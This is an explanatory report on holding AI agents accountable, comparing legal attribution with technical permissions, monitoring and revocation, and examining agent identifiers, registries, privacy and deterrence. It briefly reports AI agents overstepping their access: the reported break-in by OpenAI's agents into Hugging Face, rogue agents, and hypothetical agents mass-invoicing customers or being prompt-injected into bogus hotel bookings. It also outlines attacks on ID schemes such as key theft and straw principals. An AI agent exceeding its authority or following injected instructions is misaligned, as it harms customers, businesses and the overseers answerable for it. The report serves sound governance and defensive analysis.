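# Legal responsibility and technical limits for AI agents: whether identifiers and registries constrain behaviour, and how to combine them with permissions and monitoring

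## What legal attribution and technical constraints each do

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions through software tools or accounts without a person approving each one. It breaks a goal into steps and carries them out, for example by logging into applications, sending email, running code or spending money. Tanel Tammet, a professor of applied artificial intelligence in Tallinn, says in ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* that ChatGPT in conversation will not go into the user's computer and open files, whereas an agent is made to do that. Businesses give agents the access they need for this work, including credentials, accounts, systems and sometimes payment information, according to the US law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

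The two ways to govern what an agent does with that access are legal attribution and technical constraints. Legal attribution assigns the agent's action to a person or company, who then bears the legal consequences. Technical constraints limit, monitor or stop the agent's actions. People call both "accountability" or "control" in public debate, although they work on different things and at different times.

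### A wrong invoice, sent thousands of times

TechRadar's *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, an opinion piece by the managing director of Estonia's e-Residency programme, gives an everyday example. An employee may bill the wrong customer, but an agent with access to the whole customer database may misunderstand an instruction and send the same invoice to thousands of customers.

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler with 6,000 customers asks its agent to bill one of them for a late delivery. The agent misreads the request and sends the invoice to all 6,000, at two a second, which takes 50 minutes. Some customers pay, and all of them have now seen what one customer bought and at what price.

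The developer is the company that built the model or the agent. The operator, often called the "deployer" in statutes, runs the agent and gives it access to the database. The principal is the party on whose behalf the agent acts. Here the wholesaler is both operator and principal, but if an outside bookkeeper ran the agent for the wholesaler, the bookkeeper would be the operator and the wholesaler would be the principal. The responsible party is whichever of them the law holds answerable for the invoices, and the software does not determine which one that is.

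An identifier is a code or cryptographic key that singles out one agent, or one running copy of it. A registry is a record, which a state or third party may keep, that links identifiers to responsible parties. A credential is a digitally signed statement that an agent shows to prove who is responsible for it or what it may do. A permission is a machine-enforced rule about which resources an agent may use and which actions it may take. TechRadar's examples are an agent that can view financial information but not change it, one that can prepare a payment but not approve it, and one that can order only from named suppliers up to a fixed amount. Such permissions can expire automatically after one transaction or one working day.

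Monitoring means watching the agent's actions as they happen. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an "oversight layer" that combines a system for detecting when someone should step in with an interface through which a person or a trusted program can reject the action. Without the interface, monitoring can record a harmful action but provides no way to stop it.

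A mandate is a grant of authority from the principal to the agent, with stated limits, which the principal can withdraw. The problem at the wholesaler was that the agent's mandate covered one customer while its permissions covered 6,000. More generally, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says that the access keys and tokens agents use today define what an agent can technically do inside another system, but do not carry the legal documents that define its authority.

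In the law of agency, an agent is a person who can create legal relations between a principal and third parties. A principal who wants to avoid the consequences usually argues that no such relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. An AI agent does comparable work but is not a person. *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, in Solicitors Journal, explains that in most jurisdictions only something with legal personality can be liable. A claim over the invoices therefore has to be made against a human being or a company. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, the airline argued that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called the submission "remarkable" and rejected it.

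### The two causal routes

Legal attribution works by influencing how people behave. A manager who expects the firm to answer for an agent's mistakes will choose, configure and supervise the agent differently from one who expects to blame the software. In September 2026, several US senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

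At the wholesaler, this effect comes mostly before the error. The manager tests the agent on a few dummy accounts, gives it access to one customer's record instead of the whole database, or has an employee approve outgoing mail. During the 50 minutes, attribution does nothing unless fear of a claim has already led the wholesaler to have someone watch the agent. Afterwards, attribution helps customers who paid recover their money and gives the customer whose prices leaked someone to claim against. It also leads the wholesaler to set up the next billing run more carefully, and other firms that hear of the case may do the same.

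Blycha and colleagues doubt that this correction works for software as it does for people. An adult who breaks the law feels the sanction and remembers it. When a child breaks a rule, the law brings in a parent, which works because the parent can keep up with the child and correct each act. A company acts through employees and directors, who can be sanctioned. With an AI agent, the person held liable was absent when the agent acted and cannot review thousands of actions as they happen. They write that a sanction after the event has no demonstrated effect on the agent's own next act.

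They are promoting an architecture of their own, and they leave open the empirical question of whether agents change their behaviour even when an action is refused or their authority is withdrawn. The argument also proves less than it first seems to, because the wholesaler can rewrite the agent's permissions the morning after a lawsuit, whether or not the agent learns anything from it. But liability affects the agent only through someone who reconfigures it, retrains it or switches it off, and the agent can repeat its mistake many times before that person acts.

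A technical constraint acts on the agent, either by making an action impossible or by detecting it in time to stop it. If the wholesaler's mail system lets the agent draft invoices but not send them, the agent cannot carry out the mass mailing, whatever it has misunderstood. A cap of 20 messages an hour does not prevent the error but limits it to 20 customers in the first hour. A monitor might detect the same invoice number going to different addresses and suspend the account, but if that takes a minute, about 120 customers will already have received the invoice.

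After the error, the main technical step is revocation, which means withdrawing a credential or mandate so that systems refuse the agent's later actions. How fast it works depends on how often those systems check. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Chinese national identity system that its authors helped to build, points out that if a service verifies a credential at every call, revocation takes effect at the next call. A mail server that checks only at login would let the agent continue until the session ended. Software may also be able to reverse the false entries in the wholesaler's accounts, but it cannot make customers forget a price, and permissions do not oblige anyone to pay compensation.

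Permissions have another weakness. On the last day of the month, the wholesaler may well want the agent to write to all 6,000 customers. A rule about who may receive mail then can't block a ruinous billing run without also blocking a correct one, so some person or program has to read the invoices. He and colleagues argue for attribution on the grounds that no preventive system catches everything, and that the injured party needs a defendant for the harms it misses. That is a good reason to keep attribution, but it doesn't settle how much harm preventive systems should be allowed to miss.

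In practice, legal attribution and technical constraints support each other. An operator worried about liability can control an agent mainly by installing technical constraints, so attribution often works by prompting operators to install them. A court may later use monitoring records to establish who approved what. A permission restriction, however, stops the agent whether or not anyone would have been liable, provided that someone has written it.

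### What a licence plate does

Identifiers and registries do not, by themselves, create legal liability or technically constrain an agent. Chan and colleagues compare them to the licence plates and registries that connect cars to drivers, and Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) use the licence plate comparison for their own proposal. A plate lets someone who saw a car find out through the registry whom to ask about it, but it does not slow the car. Whether the driver then pays a fine depends on a traffic law and an authority that applies it. Keeping cars out of a street takes a barrier, which works whether or not they have plates.

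In this comparison, the traffic law is the liability rule and the barrier is the permission. Hadfield and colleagues propose an identifier that links an agent to a legal person through a registry, and a separate "agent profile" that can record what the agent may do and who authorised it. The profile only provides information, so a bank or shop that reads it still needs a system that turns the agent away.

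An identifier may add little in the invoice case. The wholesaler's name is on each invoice, so customers already know where to complain and would learn nothing more from a registry entry for the agent. An entry would help if a fraudster had run the agent from anonymous accounts, or if the work had passed through several companies. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes chains in which one company's agent passes a subtask to a second company's agent, which calls a third. The operator at the top may not know which agents took part.

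Statute, case law and contract determine who pays. Srinivasan cites California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, under which a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule removes that defence without needing a registry, but it does not settle how several defendants should share the loss. Dickinson Wright's lawyers describe a federal bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would expose both builders and operators to liability for hacking by agents. A large provider's commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. According to Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, gaps remain, especially for developers. Even with a flawless identifier, the wholesaler and the developer would still have these questions to argue about.

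The person a registry identifies may not be the one responsible. A number plate leads to the car's registered keeper, who may have lent it to a friend, and an agent registry may lead to a legal person who is a front for someone else. A code alone also doesn't prove that the agent presenting it is the one in the register. Estonia has been drafting a law on codes for agents. In ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, a manager at Cybernetica, a company that helped build the country's digital state, objected that "registration alone gives us nothing" without a strong means of authentication or signing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and acquire new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company may close it and open another.

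### Four positions and what divides them

Nearly everyone in this debate wants both law and engineering, but they disagree about which to rely on more. Most views fall into four positions.

- Rely on legal responsibility: tie consequential actions to a person or company, make that party answer for the harm, and let it decide which precautions are worth their cost. The White House leans this way, since it prefers lawsuits to new rules according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, though experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents.
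- Rely on technical limits: permissions, monitoring and containment, which means running the agent in an environment from which it should reach only approved systems. These work at the agent's own speed, and they do not depend on whether the operator fears a court.
- Make the agent itself answerable in law, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose, through a corporation that humans own and AI systems run, so that damages drain resources the systems need for their goals. They regard tying actions to humans as necessary, and as insufficient where humans cannot fully control their agents.
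- Join legal authority to machine checks, as Blycha and colleagues propose, by putting the mandate into a form that software can read and testing each action against it before the action goes ahead. The wholesaler's mail system would then have compared every address with the instruction to bill one customer, and refused 5,999 of them.

The choice among these depends first on whether traceability changes conduct. The case for attribution depends on someone expecting to be found and made to pay. That expectation may be weak if an operator is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award, or thinks nobody will look. Societies have long registered other things, and the results offer some evidence of how much a register does by itself.

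Real incidents also provide evidence of what tracing and containment achieve. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators traced them to the company, but only after the break-in. The usefulness of that tracing and the reasons containment failed are relevant to all four positions.

The remaining dispute is over which actions must be constrained beforehand rather than left to liability. The wholesaler can apologise, refund the money and send a correction, and a court can award damages for most of the remaining harm. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter identification before an agent can open a bank account, rent AI chips or synthesise biological material. With biological material, even a perfect trace may come too late, because damages cannot recall a pathogen and few operators could afford them.

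## How an agent's action is traced to a person or company

Suppose an agent reserves all 40 rooms of a small hotel for a holiday weekend under invented guest names, and nobody arrives. The hotel has only a log of the requests its booking system received, which, unlike an invoice, doesn't name the sender. To claim its losses, the hotel must find out which agent sent the requests, and then which person or company is responsible for that agent.

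Tracing, according to He and colleagues, requires one link from the action to the agent and another from the agent to its principal. They hold that only attribution gives an injured party a legal remedy. Different records support each link, and a legal proceeding joins them. If the first link is missing, a registry may list thousands of agents and their owners but offer no way to connect any of them to the 40 bookings. If only the second is missing, the hotel can show that a single agent made every booking, and can block it, but has nobody to sue.

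### Where the proposal began

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. They proposed this because two instances of the same model can behave quite differently if their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one, or one malfunctioned. Existing labels do not reliably distinguish between instances. A user account does not distinguish between two agents of the same user. An API token, the password-like code with which a program uses an online service, does not identify an agent across different services. Any attacker can copy a system's name into a request.

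An ID in this proposal consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with attributes that don't have to name the user: the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this instance or were created by it.

A year later, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues separated the parts more clearly. Identity binding verifies someone's identity and links it to an agent or its actions. Certification attaches claims to an agent that others can check, such as which tools it can reach or how it handles confidential data. The agent ID contains the certificates and any bound identity. The hotel's lawsuit depends on identity binding, while a certificate, or the lack of one, might have led the hotel to turn the agent away beforehand.

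They also warn that certificates can mislead. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

### From registration to disclosure

Most designs follow roughly the same sequence. For the hotel it would run like this:

1. The principal proves its identity to a registry, or to an identity service that the registry trusts.
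2. The agent's software creates a key pair: a private key, which stays with the agent, and a public key, which anyone may see.
3. The principal registers the public key, and the registry issues a credential stating that the key belongs to an agent with a verified principal.
4. When the agent asks for a room, its software computes a signature from the text of the request and the private key. It sends the request, the signature and the credential together.
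5. The hotel's system checks the signature with the public key, checks the registry's own signature on the credential, makes sure that nobody has revoked the credential, and stores the record.
6. After the loss, the hotel or a court takes the stored record to the registry, which looks up the principal. If the registry keeps names confidential, it discloses this one only under the legal process that its rules require.

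The signature is the main evidence connecting the action to the agent. Sign(private key, *m*) produces a signature *s* for the request *m*, and Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) returns "true" only if *s* came from the matching private key and *m* has not changed since. If the hotel later altered "one night" to "three nights" in its log to enlarge its claim, the check would fail. The request also has to contain a time or a one-off number, because otherwise an eavesdropper could resend a valid request.

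Chan and colleagues describe three attacks on such a system. An attacker may alter an ID on its way to the hotel, which an encrypted connection protects against. An attacker may also invent an ID and attribute it to a genuine issuer, which the issuer's signature protects against. Finally, an attacker may attach somebody else's genuine ID to their own agent, which a signature tied to each output protects against. The hotel must also trust the issuer, and cryptography can't provide that trust.

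Alibaba Cloud's *Register your first agent* describes registration on a commercial platform. The operator chooses an approved registrant, enters the agent's address, proves control of a domain by adding a record to it, and submits a certificate request generated on the operator's own machine. CNNIC, which administers China's .cn domain, issues the certificate. The certificate ties the agent to a domain and a registrant, so its usefulness to the hotel depends on how carefully somebody checked the registrant.

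Even a valid signature shows only that the agent's key produced the request. The hotel needs other evidence to establish whether the principal authorised the agent to book 40 rooms.

### Session, call or message

An agent can sign when it opens a session, each time it calls a service, or again for each message within the session. The actions that leave an identity-bearing record make up what He and colleagues call the "accountability surface", and they treat its size as a design choice. In their own system, the agent signs each call to a service that requires accountability, while other services may accept calls with no credential. Chan and colleagues think it is probably infeasible to link single mouse clicks to an identity, and ask whether it would be better to link groups of actions.

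Suppose the agent makes 40 hotel bookings, one every 30 seconds, and the registry revokes its credential just after the tenth. A hotel that checks the credential only at login accepts all 40 bookings unless it ends the session itself, while one that checks on every call refuses the last 30. Each check has to use a current list of revoked credentials, so a hotel that downloads the list only once a day gains little from checking every call.

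Which actions an agent signs also affects the evidence. If it signs only at login, the signature shows that the agent opened the session, but its owner can argue that an intruder then took over the session and made the bookings. The hotel has only its own log to rebut this. Forty signed calls would be much stronger evidence, unless the intruder also had the key. If the agent promised the hotel's own booking agent during the session that it would pay a cancellation fee, a signature on that message would cover the promise, but a signature on the final call might not. Each additional signature ties another action to the key and gives the service another chance to refuse.

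The drawback of signing each call is that it creates a fuller record of what somebody's agent does, because the signatures link all of the agent's calls within one service over months or years.

Signing every call also speeds up only the last stage of revocation. In the system He and colleagues describe, blocking a person's agents through the registry requires a formal request from an authorised government agency. The researchers have not settled which agencies qualify, whether the block covers existing credentials or only new ones, or how the person could appeal. If the request takes a day to prepare, the agent will have finished the bookings long before it arrives, so the hotel's best defence is to refuse the agent without waiting for the block.

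### Two designs that hide the principal

A company that sends an agent to check a competitor's prices has an ordinary reason not to give its name to every website the agent visits. Two designs published in the summer of 2026 are meant to hide the principal's name from counterparties while keeping the principal traceable.

One proposal comes from a workshop on 8 and 9 August with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry. As Hadfield and colleagues describe it, an agent registers through a third party, which links it to a principal and gives the agent a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In identity engineering, "pairwise" normally means that a party shows a different identifier to each counterparty, so two hotels comparing records would find no identifier in common. Either hotel can still ask the registry to trace the identifier it has.

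An agent's optional profile would normally list the scope of its authority, the models and evaluations behind it, and its principal's name. A counterparty can ignore identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or query parts of the profile. A hotel might check nothing for a one-room booking but ask for the principal's name before accepting a booking for 40 rooms. For more privacy, a neutral escrow could hold the sensitive data and release it only under due process after an agent has caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could begin with existing standards and without a new law. They do not specify who would run the registry or how thoroughly it would check principals, and both strongly affect whether a trace would identify someone who can be held responsible.

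The other design is the Chinese national system that He and colleagues helped to build, which divides the registry's knowledge between two public bodies. They call this "split-knowledge binding". An individual first passes a face check at the identity service of the Ministry of Public Security. The service confirms to the State Information Center, a body under the national planning agency, that the person is real, and gives it a reference number instead of a name. The number stays the same for that person at the Center but would be different at any other organisation. The Center then links the number to the person's agents and their public keys. (Companies go through a separate check against the national register of organisations.)

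The ministry can therefore match the number to a name, but it has no record of the agents. The Center records which number each agent is registered under without knowing whose number it is. Services that deal with the agent never see the number. To trace the hotel's agent, a legal authority would first compel the Center to disclose the number and then compel the ministry to identify its holder.

| Who wants the principal's name | Pairwise identifier (Hadfield and colleagues) | Split link (He and colleagues) |
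|---|---|---|
| One hotel | Gets it only if the agent's profile shares it | Sees only that a verified principal exists |
| Several hotels pooling records | Find no common identifier, though shared profile data or behaviour may give the agent away | Can match the agent's public address, which is the same everywhere, but not the name |
| A thief or dishonest employee at the registry | May find it, unless an escrow holds it elsewhere | Finds half of the link |
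| A government with power to compel | Has to compel one registry or escrow | Has to compel two agencies, both its own |
| An injured customer | Asks the registry, or goes through legal process if an escrow holds the name | Has to set off a legal process |

The Chinese design protects better against a leak at the registry but worse against businesses that pool their records. It is weakest against abuse by the state. He and colleagues write that no technical control blocks an improper request, that the person does not learn of the trace, and that no oversight body can currently reconstruct a trace by combining the two agencies' logs. They concede that a cryptographic threshold scheme, which makes a trace impossible unless a set number of separate key-holders cooperate, would resist abuse better. They used the split between the two agencies because the ministry's identity service already worked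 that way.

The paper is an insiders' account. The lead author founded and runs Red Date Technology, which co-developed the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it, and his co-authors work for public bodies involved in the system. The paper reports no deployment data, and outsiders cannot reproduce the system. The authors commit in advance to publishing how often anyone uses the trace, if the government clears the figure. They also commit to not treating a count of zero as proof that the system works, since zero could equally mean that hardly anyone had signed up.

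They planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether they did. Similar announcements from those months concern other schemes. 新华网's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reported a trial that began in Xiamen on 18 September, which is part of a network that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is building. CNNIC is a partner in He and colleagues' system, but the agent platform it launched with Alibaba Cloud appears to be separate, since IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) mentions neither the State Information Center nor the ministry.

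By July 2026, 40 million people had obtained a digital identity from the ministry's identity service, and it had carried out 280 million authentications, according to police figures in *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 筑牢数字屏障守护公民个人身份信息安全* (管, 2026). These figures cover the whole service and are not evidence that anyone has used it to register an agent.

### Copies, sub-agents and chains of companies

Unlike a person, a registered agent may not remain a single entity. Hadfield and colleagues point out that software can fork, clone itself or merge, and they want a protocol that records an agent's genealogy and works whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They state this as a requirement but don't explain how to meet it.

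In 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested that when a conversation splits into two branches, each branch should get a new ID linked to its ancestor's, and that a session should keep its ID when a user reloads it. This can work where a company runs the agent and sees the split. A user can defeat it by pasting the old conversation into a new session, or by combining instances from two companies in a program that neither company sees.

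Under the Chinese design, sub-agents that connect to the identity system through their parent also use its keys, so their signatures look identical. If one of 40 sub-agents goes wrong, its actions can be traced only to the group. This is enough for the hotel's claim, because the group has a single principal, but it doesn't help find the fault. Revoking the shared credential would presumably stop the other 39 too.

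Chains of agents from several companies, which Srinivasan described, are harder to trace because each company is a separate principal. Say a travel firm's agent passes a booking to a second company's agent, which passes it to a third company's agent, which contacts the hotel. The signature in the hotel's log leads to the third company. Tracing the booking back to the travel firm requires every company to have kept its own hand-over records. If each hand-over has a 90% chance of leaving a usable record, independently of the others, a chain of five hand-overs leaves a complete trail only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

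Chan and colleagues give a hypothetical criminal example in which a fraudster's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies and has each of them make scam calls. The telephone provider stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record, and the police follow the links between child and parent agents back to the fraudster, getting a warrant for the AI companies' logs if necessary. Chan and colleagues think the police could probably identify the fraudster through internet addresses too, so IDs may only save time. Tracing by ID also fails if one of the companies issues no IDs or if the fraudster runs the agents without a company's help.

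The hotel may not need to trace the whole chain. If the law lets it claim from the third company, that company can claim from the second, and each then has a reason to demand identification from the agents it deals with. Tracing is harder across borders. He and colleagues note that no mutual recognition agreement for agent identities exists yet. They argue that countries with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and predict that trade between agents will split into the same two groups of countries.

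### Straw principals, stolen keys and hijacked agents

Someone who plans to defraud hotels will not register under their own name. They can pay, pressure or trick another person into passing the identity check, then run agents under that person's entry. He and colleagues call this a "straw principal". The cryptography works, but the trace ends at a real person who may know nothing about the fraud and be unable to pay for the losses. He and colleagues write that every real-name registration system has produced a black market in verified accounts, and they assume theirs will too.

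The design by He and colleagues makes it easy to use a straw person, because someone who passes the face check once can then add any number of agents. Repeating the check for each agent would make more work for the fraudster, but also for everyone else. An authority can also block the straw person's agents through their shared reference number without learning the person's name. But He and colleagues accept that finding whoever recruited the straw person takes ordinary police work.

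A thief who steals a private key can produce signatures that pass every check, and the trace then leads to the victim of the theft. He et al. claim that their system prevents anyone from framing an innocent principal, but this depends on registrations being hard to forge, and their analysis excludes key theft from the principal's own device. Chan et al. worry about false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to expose a flaw in the ID system, and they recommend that investigators not treat an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence. Storing the key in a chip that does not release it makes theft harder, and quick revocation limits what a thief can do with a stolen key.

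An attacker may not need the key. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page or message, and the agent reads it and follows it as an instruction. The agent then books the 40 rooms and signs for them. The signature is genuine and the registry entry is correct, so the trace leads to the principal, but nothing in it points to the attacker. To show what happened, the principal needs a log of what the agent read. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could certify that an injection occurred when someone seeks to undo the agent's action. Whether the principal should still pay the hotel is a question for liability law.

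### Agents that never register

An agent without a credential has no registry entry to look up. Registration in the Chinese system is voluntary under present law. He et al. write that "a person who never links an agent is not responsible for it", but this can only be true of the registry's own records. If a court learned by other means whose agent had emptied the hotel, it would have no obvious reason to excuse the owner just because the agent was unregistered.

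The usual reply is that services can give people a reason to register their agents. A telephone company could refuse a line to an agent without an ID, or a booking site could limit it to a few requests an hour. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which automated issuing security certificates to websites. Payment firms may be the first to encourage registration. According to an opinion column in OhmyNews, *KYA가 그리는 중국 에이전트 사회의 신호등*, the Payment & Clearing Association of China published a self-regulatory pact in August 2026 that opens with "know your agent" checks on who owns the agent, how far its authority extends and how to stop it. WeChat Pay and Alipay have joined.

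This works only if a service can recognise agents. An unregistered agent can pose as a human customer, and the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs are unreliable, as Chan and colleagues note. The hotel could demand identification from everyone, but that would burden its human guests with a rule meant for software.

An ID is also useful only where other parties recognise it, and so far there is little agreement among the many schemes. In June 2026, China adopted its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives them "digital ID cards" (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). Estonia plans its own code. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, has announced plans to launch an Agent Name Service built on the internet's domain name system.

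Anyone may submit working documents, called Internet-Drafts, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft for an agent registry is one author's experimental proposal and has no official standing. *Agent Identity Managenment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), another individual draft, expired in May 2026.

Some agents will avoid registered channels. An agent that breaks into the hotel's booking system has no reason to present a credential, and He and colleagues concede that investigators have only conventional evidence for harms outside signed calls. Hadfield and colleagues expect future attacks to be harder to attribute than the one on Hugging Face, either because a human attacker hides or because an AI system with no principal runs on computers that nobody monitors closely. If most legitimate agents carry IDs, a registry can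 help mainly by letting investigators rule those agents out.

### The privacy objection

People will have agents book medical appointments, apply for jobs and ask about divorce. A register that can trace these actions to a person can therefore also expose much of that person's private life.

Removing the user's name from an ID does not guarantee anonymity. Chan and colleagues point out that the times and details of activity can still identify a user, that a database linking IDs to accounts can leak, and that a government can force a company to hand it over. They also expect pressure to attach more information once IDs exist. Their 2025 paper adds that less anonymity may deter whistleblowers, and that attackers could use leaked records to pick out valuable agents.

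Both designs above partly address this, since neither gives every shop the principal's name. Rules can also restrict what services do with the records. Chinese rules on distributed digital identity, which take effect in March 2027, encourage its use to verify agents, according to Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027*. Registration is voluntary. Services may not link identifiers to their other account data without need, or use verification records to profile people for marketing, according to IT之家's *国家网信办等十一部门联合公布《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》，2027 年 3 月 1 日起施行*.

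None of that constrains the state much. The State Information Center can see all of one person's agents as a single profile, and one further order, to the ministry, reveals the person's name. Giving each agent a separate reference number would prevent the single profile but make revocation and tracing more complicated. He and colleagues acknowledge that a critic would say the system gives the state a readable map of what agents do and protects privacy only against businesses. They reply that registration is voluntary and that neither agency can name anyone alone. They also say that the design is defensible only where courts credibly constrain the tracing authority, but they decline to judge whether China's courts do, which is the main question for a reader deciding whether to copy the system.

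An alternative is the European Union's digital identity wallet, which lets users decide at each transaction what to reveal. It suits people who fear the state more than they fear companies. But if a user reveals nothing, a hotel with a claim over the agent's actions has no one to sue.

Designs that give the principal more privacy generally make identification slower for the injured party. Under the Chinese design, the hotel can't find out for itself who left it empty. It has to get an authority to open a trace, and the authority may not do so over one weekend's lost business.

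Chan and colleagues would reduce the conflict by asking for IDs only where agents can do a lot of damage, such as when making large payments or contacting people, and letting agents without IDs keep using other services. That would keep most everyday errands out of the records. It would probably also leave out a room reservation that needs no deposit, so the hotel would have no registry entry to follow.

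## The case for relying on legal responsibility

Supporters of legal responsibility argue that it can work even if tracing sometimes fails, as long as operators expect often enough that they will pay for the harm their agents do. They also argue that victims need someone to sue when prevention fails, and that an operator knows better than a regulator which data its agent touches and which mistakes would be expensive. An operator that has to pay for those mistakes will look for the cheapest way to avoid them, which might be a spending cap, a human approver, a better model or no agent at all. A rule that imposed one of these on every firm would be wasteful for some and too weak for others.

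California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), argues that the risk of liability makes people act reasonably, while immunity relieves them of the need to take care. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley predicted that developers facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Both state a principle without giving evidence that AI companies have behaved this way.

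### Four kinds of accountability

He and colleagues defend attribution by comparing it with three other kinds of accountability. The example of the hotel where an agent booked 40 rooms under invented names shows how the four kinds differ.

Under transparency, operators or the public can continuously observe what agents do, but the hotel could watch every booking arrive and still have no one to sue. Under reputation, each agent has a public identity and a track record, so the hotel could turn away an agent with a bad history, but the damage to that agent's reputation would not compensate the hotel for the empty rooms. Prevention would block the bookings before they went through, but it can fail. Attribution means that an authority can reliably trace a harmful action to a specific legal person, but only through due process. He and colleagues call this "ex-post attribution" and argue that it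 alone carries legal force. They limit the claim to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud, negligence and breach of contract, and regard the other three approaches as complementary.

As a claim about lawsuits, this is close to true by definition, since a court can't order anyone to pay until the claimant has named a defendant. To win, the hotel also needs a law that makes the defendant liable, evidence of what the agent did, and a defendant with money. Tracing the agent may still lead only to a straw principal. The evidence comes from logs and other records, which He and colleagues would class as transparency.

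The law can also compensate a victim without identifying who was at fault. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a shop that sold a defective product can become liable if it fails to name its supplier, or a responsible company in the EU, within a month of the victim's request. If the liable companies are insolvent, member states may pay victims from a compensation scheme. So a remedy usually requires someone the law has designated to pay, and a registry of agents is only one way to find them.

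### When a precaution pays

The deterrence argument can be written as a condition. An operator that cares only about money takes a precaution if

*c* < *p* × *d* × min(*L*, *A*)

Here *c* is the yearly cost of the precaution, *p* is the chance that someone traces the harm to the operator and a court holds it liable, and *d* is how much the precaution reduces the yearly chance of harm. *L* is the loss and *A* is the operator's assets. The last term is the smaller of *L* and *A*, because a court cannot collect more than the operator has.

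Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent to pay its clients' suppliers. Each year there is a 5% chance that the agent will accept a batch of forged invoices and send $2 million of the clients' money to fraudsters. For $40,000 a year, the firm could employ a part-time reviewer to approve large payments, which would cut the chance to 1%. The reviewer would prevent an expected loss of $80,000 a year (4% of $2 million), twice the cost of employing them.

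The firm compares the reviewer's $40,000 cost with its own expected saving, which is *p* × $80,000. If the firm has ample assets, it hires the reviewer only if *p* is above 50%. At 40%, the saving is $32,000 and the firm doesn't hire the reviewer. If a registry raises *p* to 80%, the saving becomes $64,000 and the firm hires the reviewer.

Now suppose the firm has only $500,000 in assets. The most the reviewer can save it is 4% of $500,000, or $20,000, even if tracing and the courts never fail, so no registry would make the reviewer worth $40,000 to this firm. A registry could still make a cheaper precaution worthwhile. If software that checks invoices against past ones cost $15,000 and worked as well as the reviewer, the firm would skip it at a 40% chance of liability, because it would save only $8,000, but buy it at 80%, because it would save $16,000.

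The registry's effect also depends on how often traced firms are held liable. *p* is roughly the chance of being traced multiplied by the chance of being held liable once traced, and a registry raises only the first. If courts held traced firms liable 80% of the time, and the registry raised the chance of tracing from 50% to 100%, *p* would rise from 40% to 80%, as above. If courts held them liable only 45% of the time, even perfect tracing would raise *p* only to 45%, and even the wealthy firm would not hire the reviewer.

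The condition leaves out lost customers, legal fees, criminal penalties and the firm's conscience, all of which strengthen deterrence. It also assumes the firm knows these probabilities, but few firms running a new kind of agent know them.

### Blaming the software

How likely a traced party is to be held liable depends on the law. The best-known decision on this, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a small sum. The airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that a traveller could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The chatbot linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within the week and got no refund.

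The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong and careless, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. The airline replied that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another, and held the airline responsible for everything on it. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

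The ruling shows that ordinary negligence law can deal with an automated system without new doctrine. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, even though the airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked. But the ruling is weak authority for harder cases, because it comes from a small-claims body, the chatbot gave information and took no actions, and nobody had to trace it because it was on the airline's own site. The case took 15 months from booking to decision. Most people would probably not pursue C$650 for that long, and every victim who gives up lowers *p*. The wholesaler that billed 6,000 customers by mistake might therefore face very few claims.

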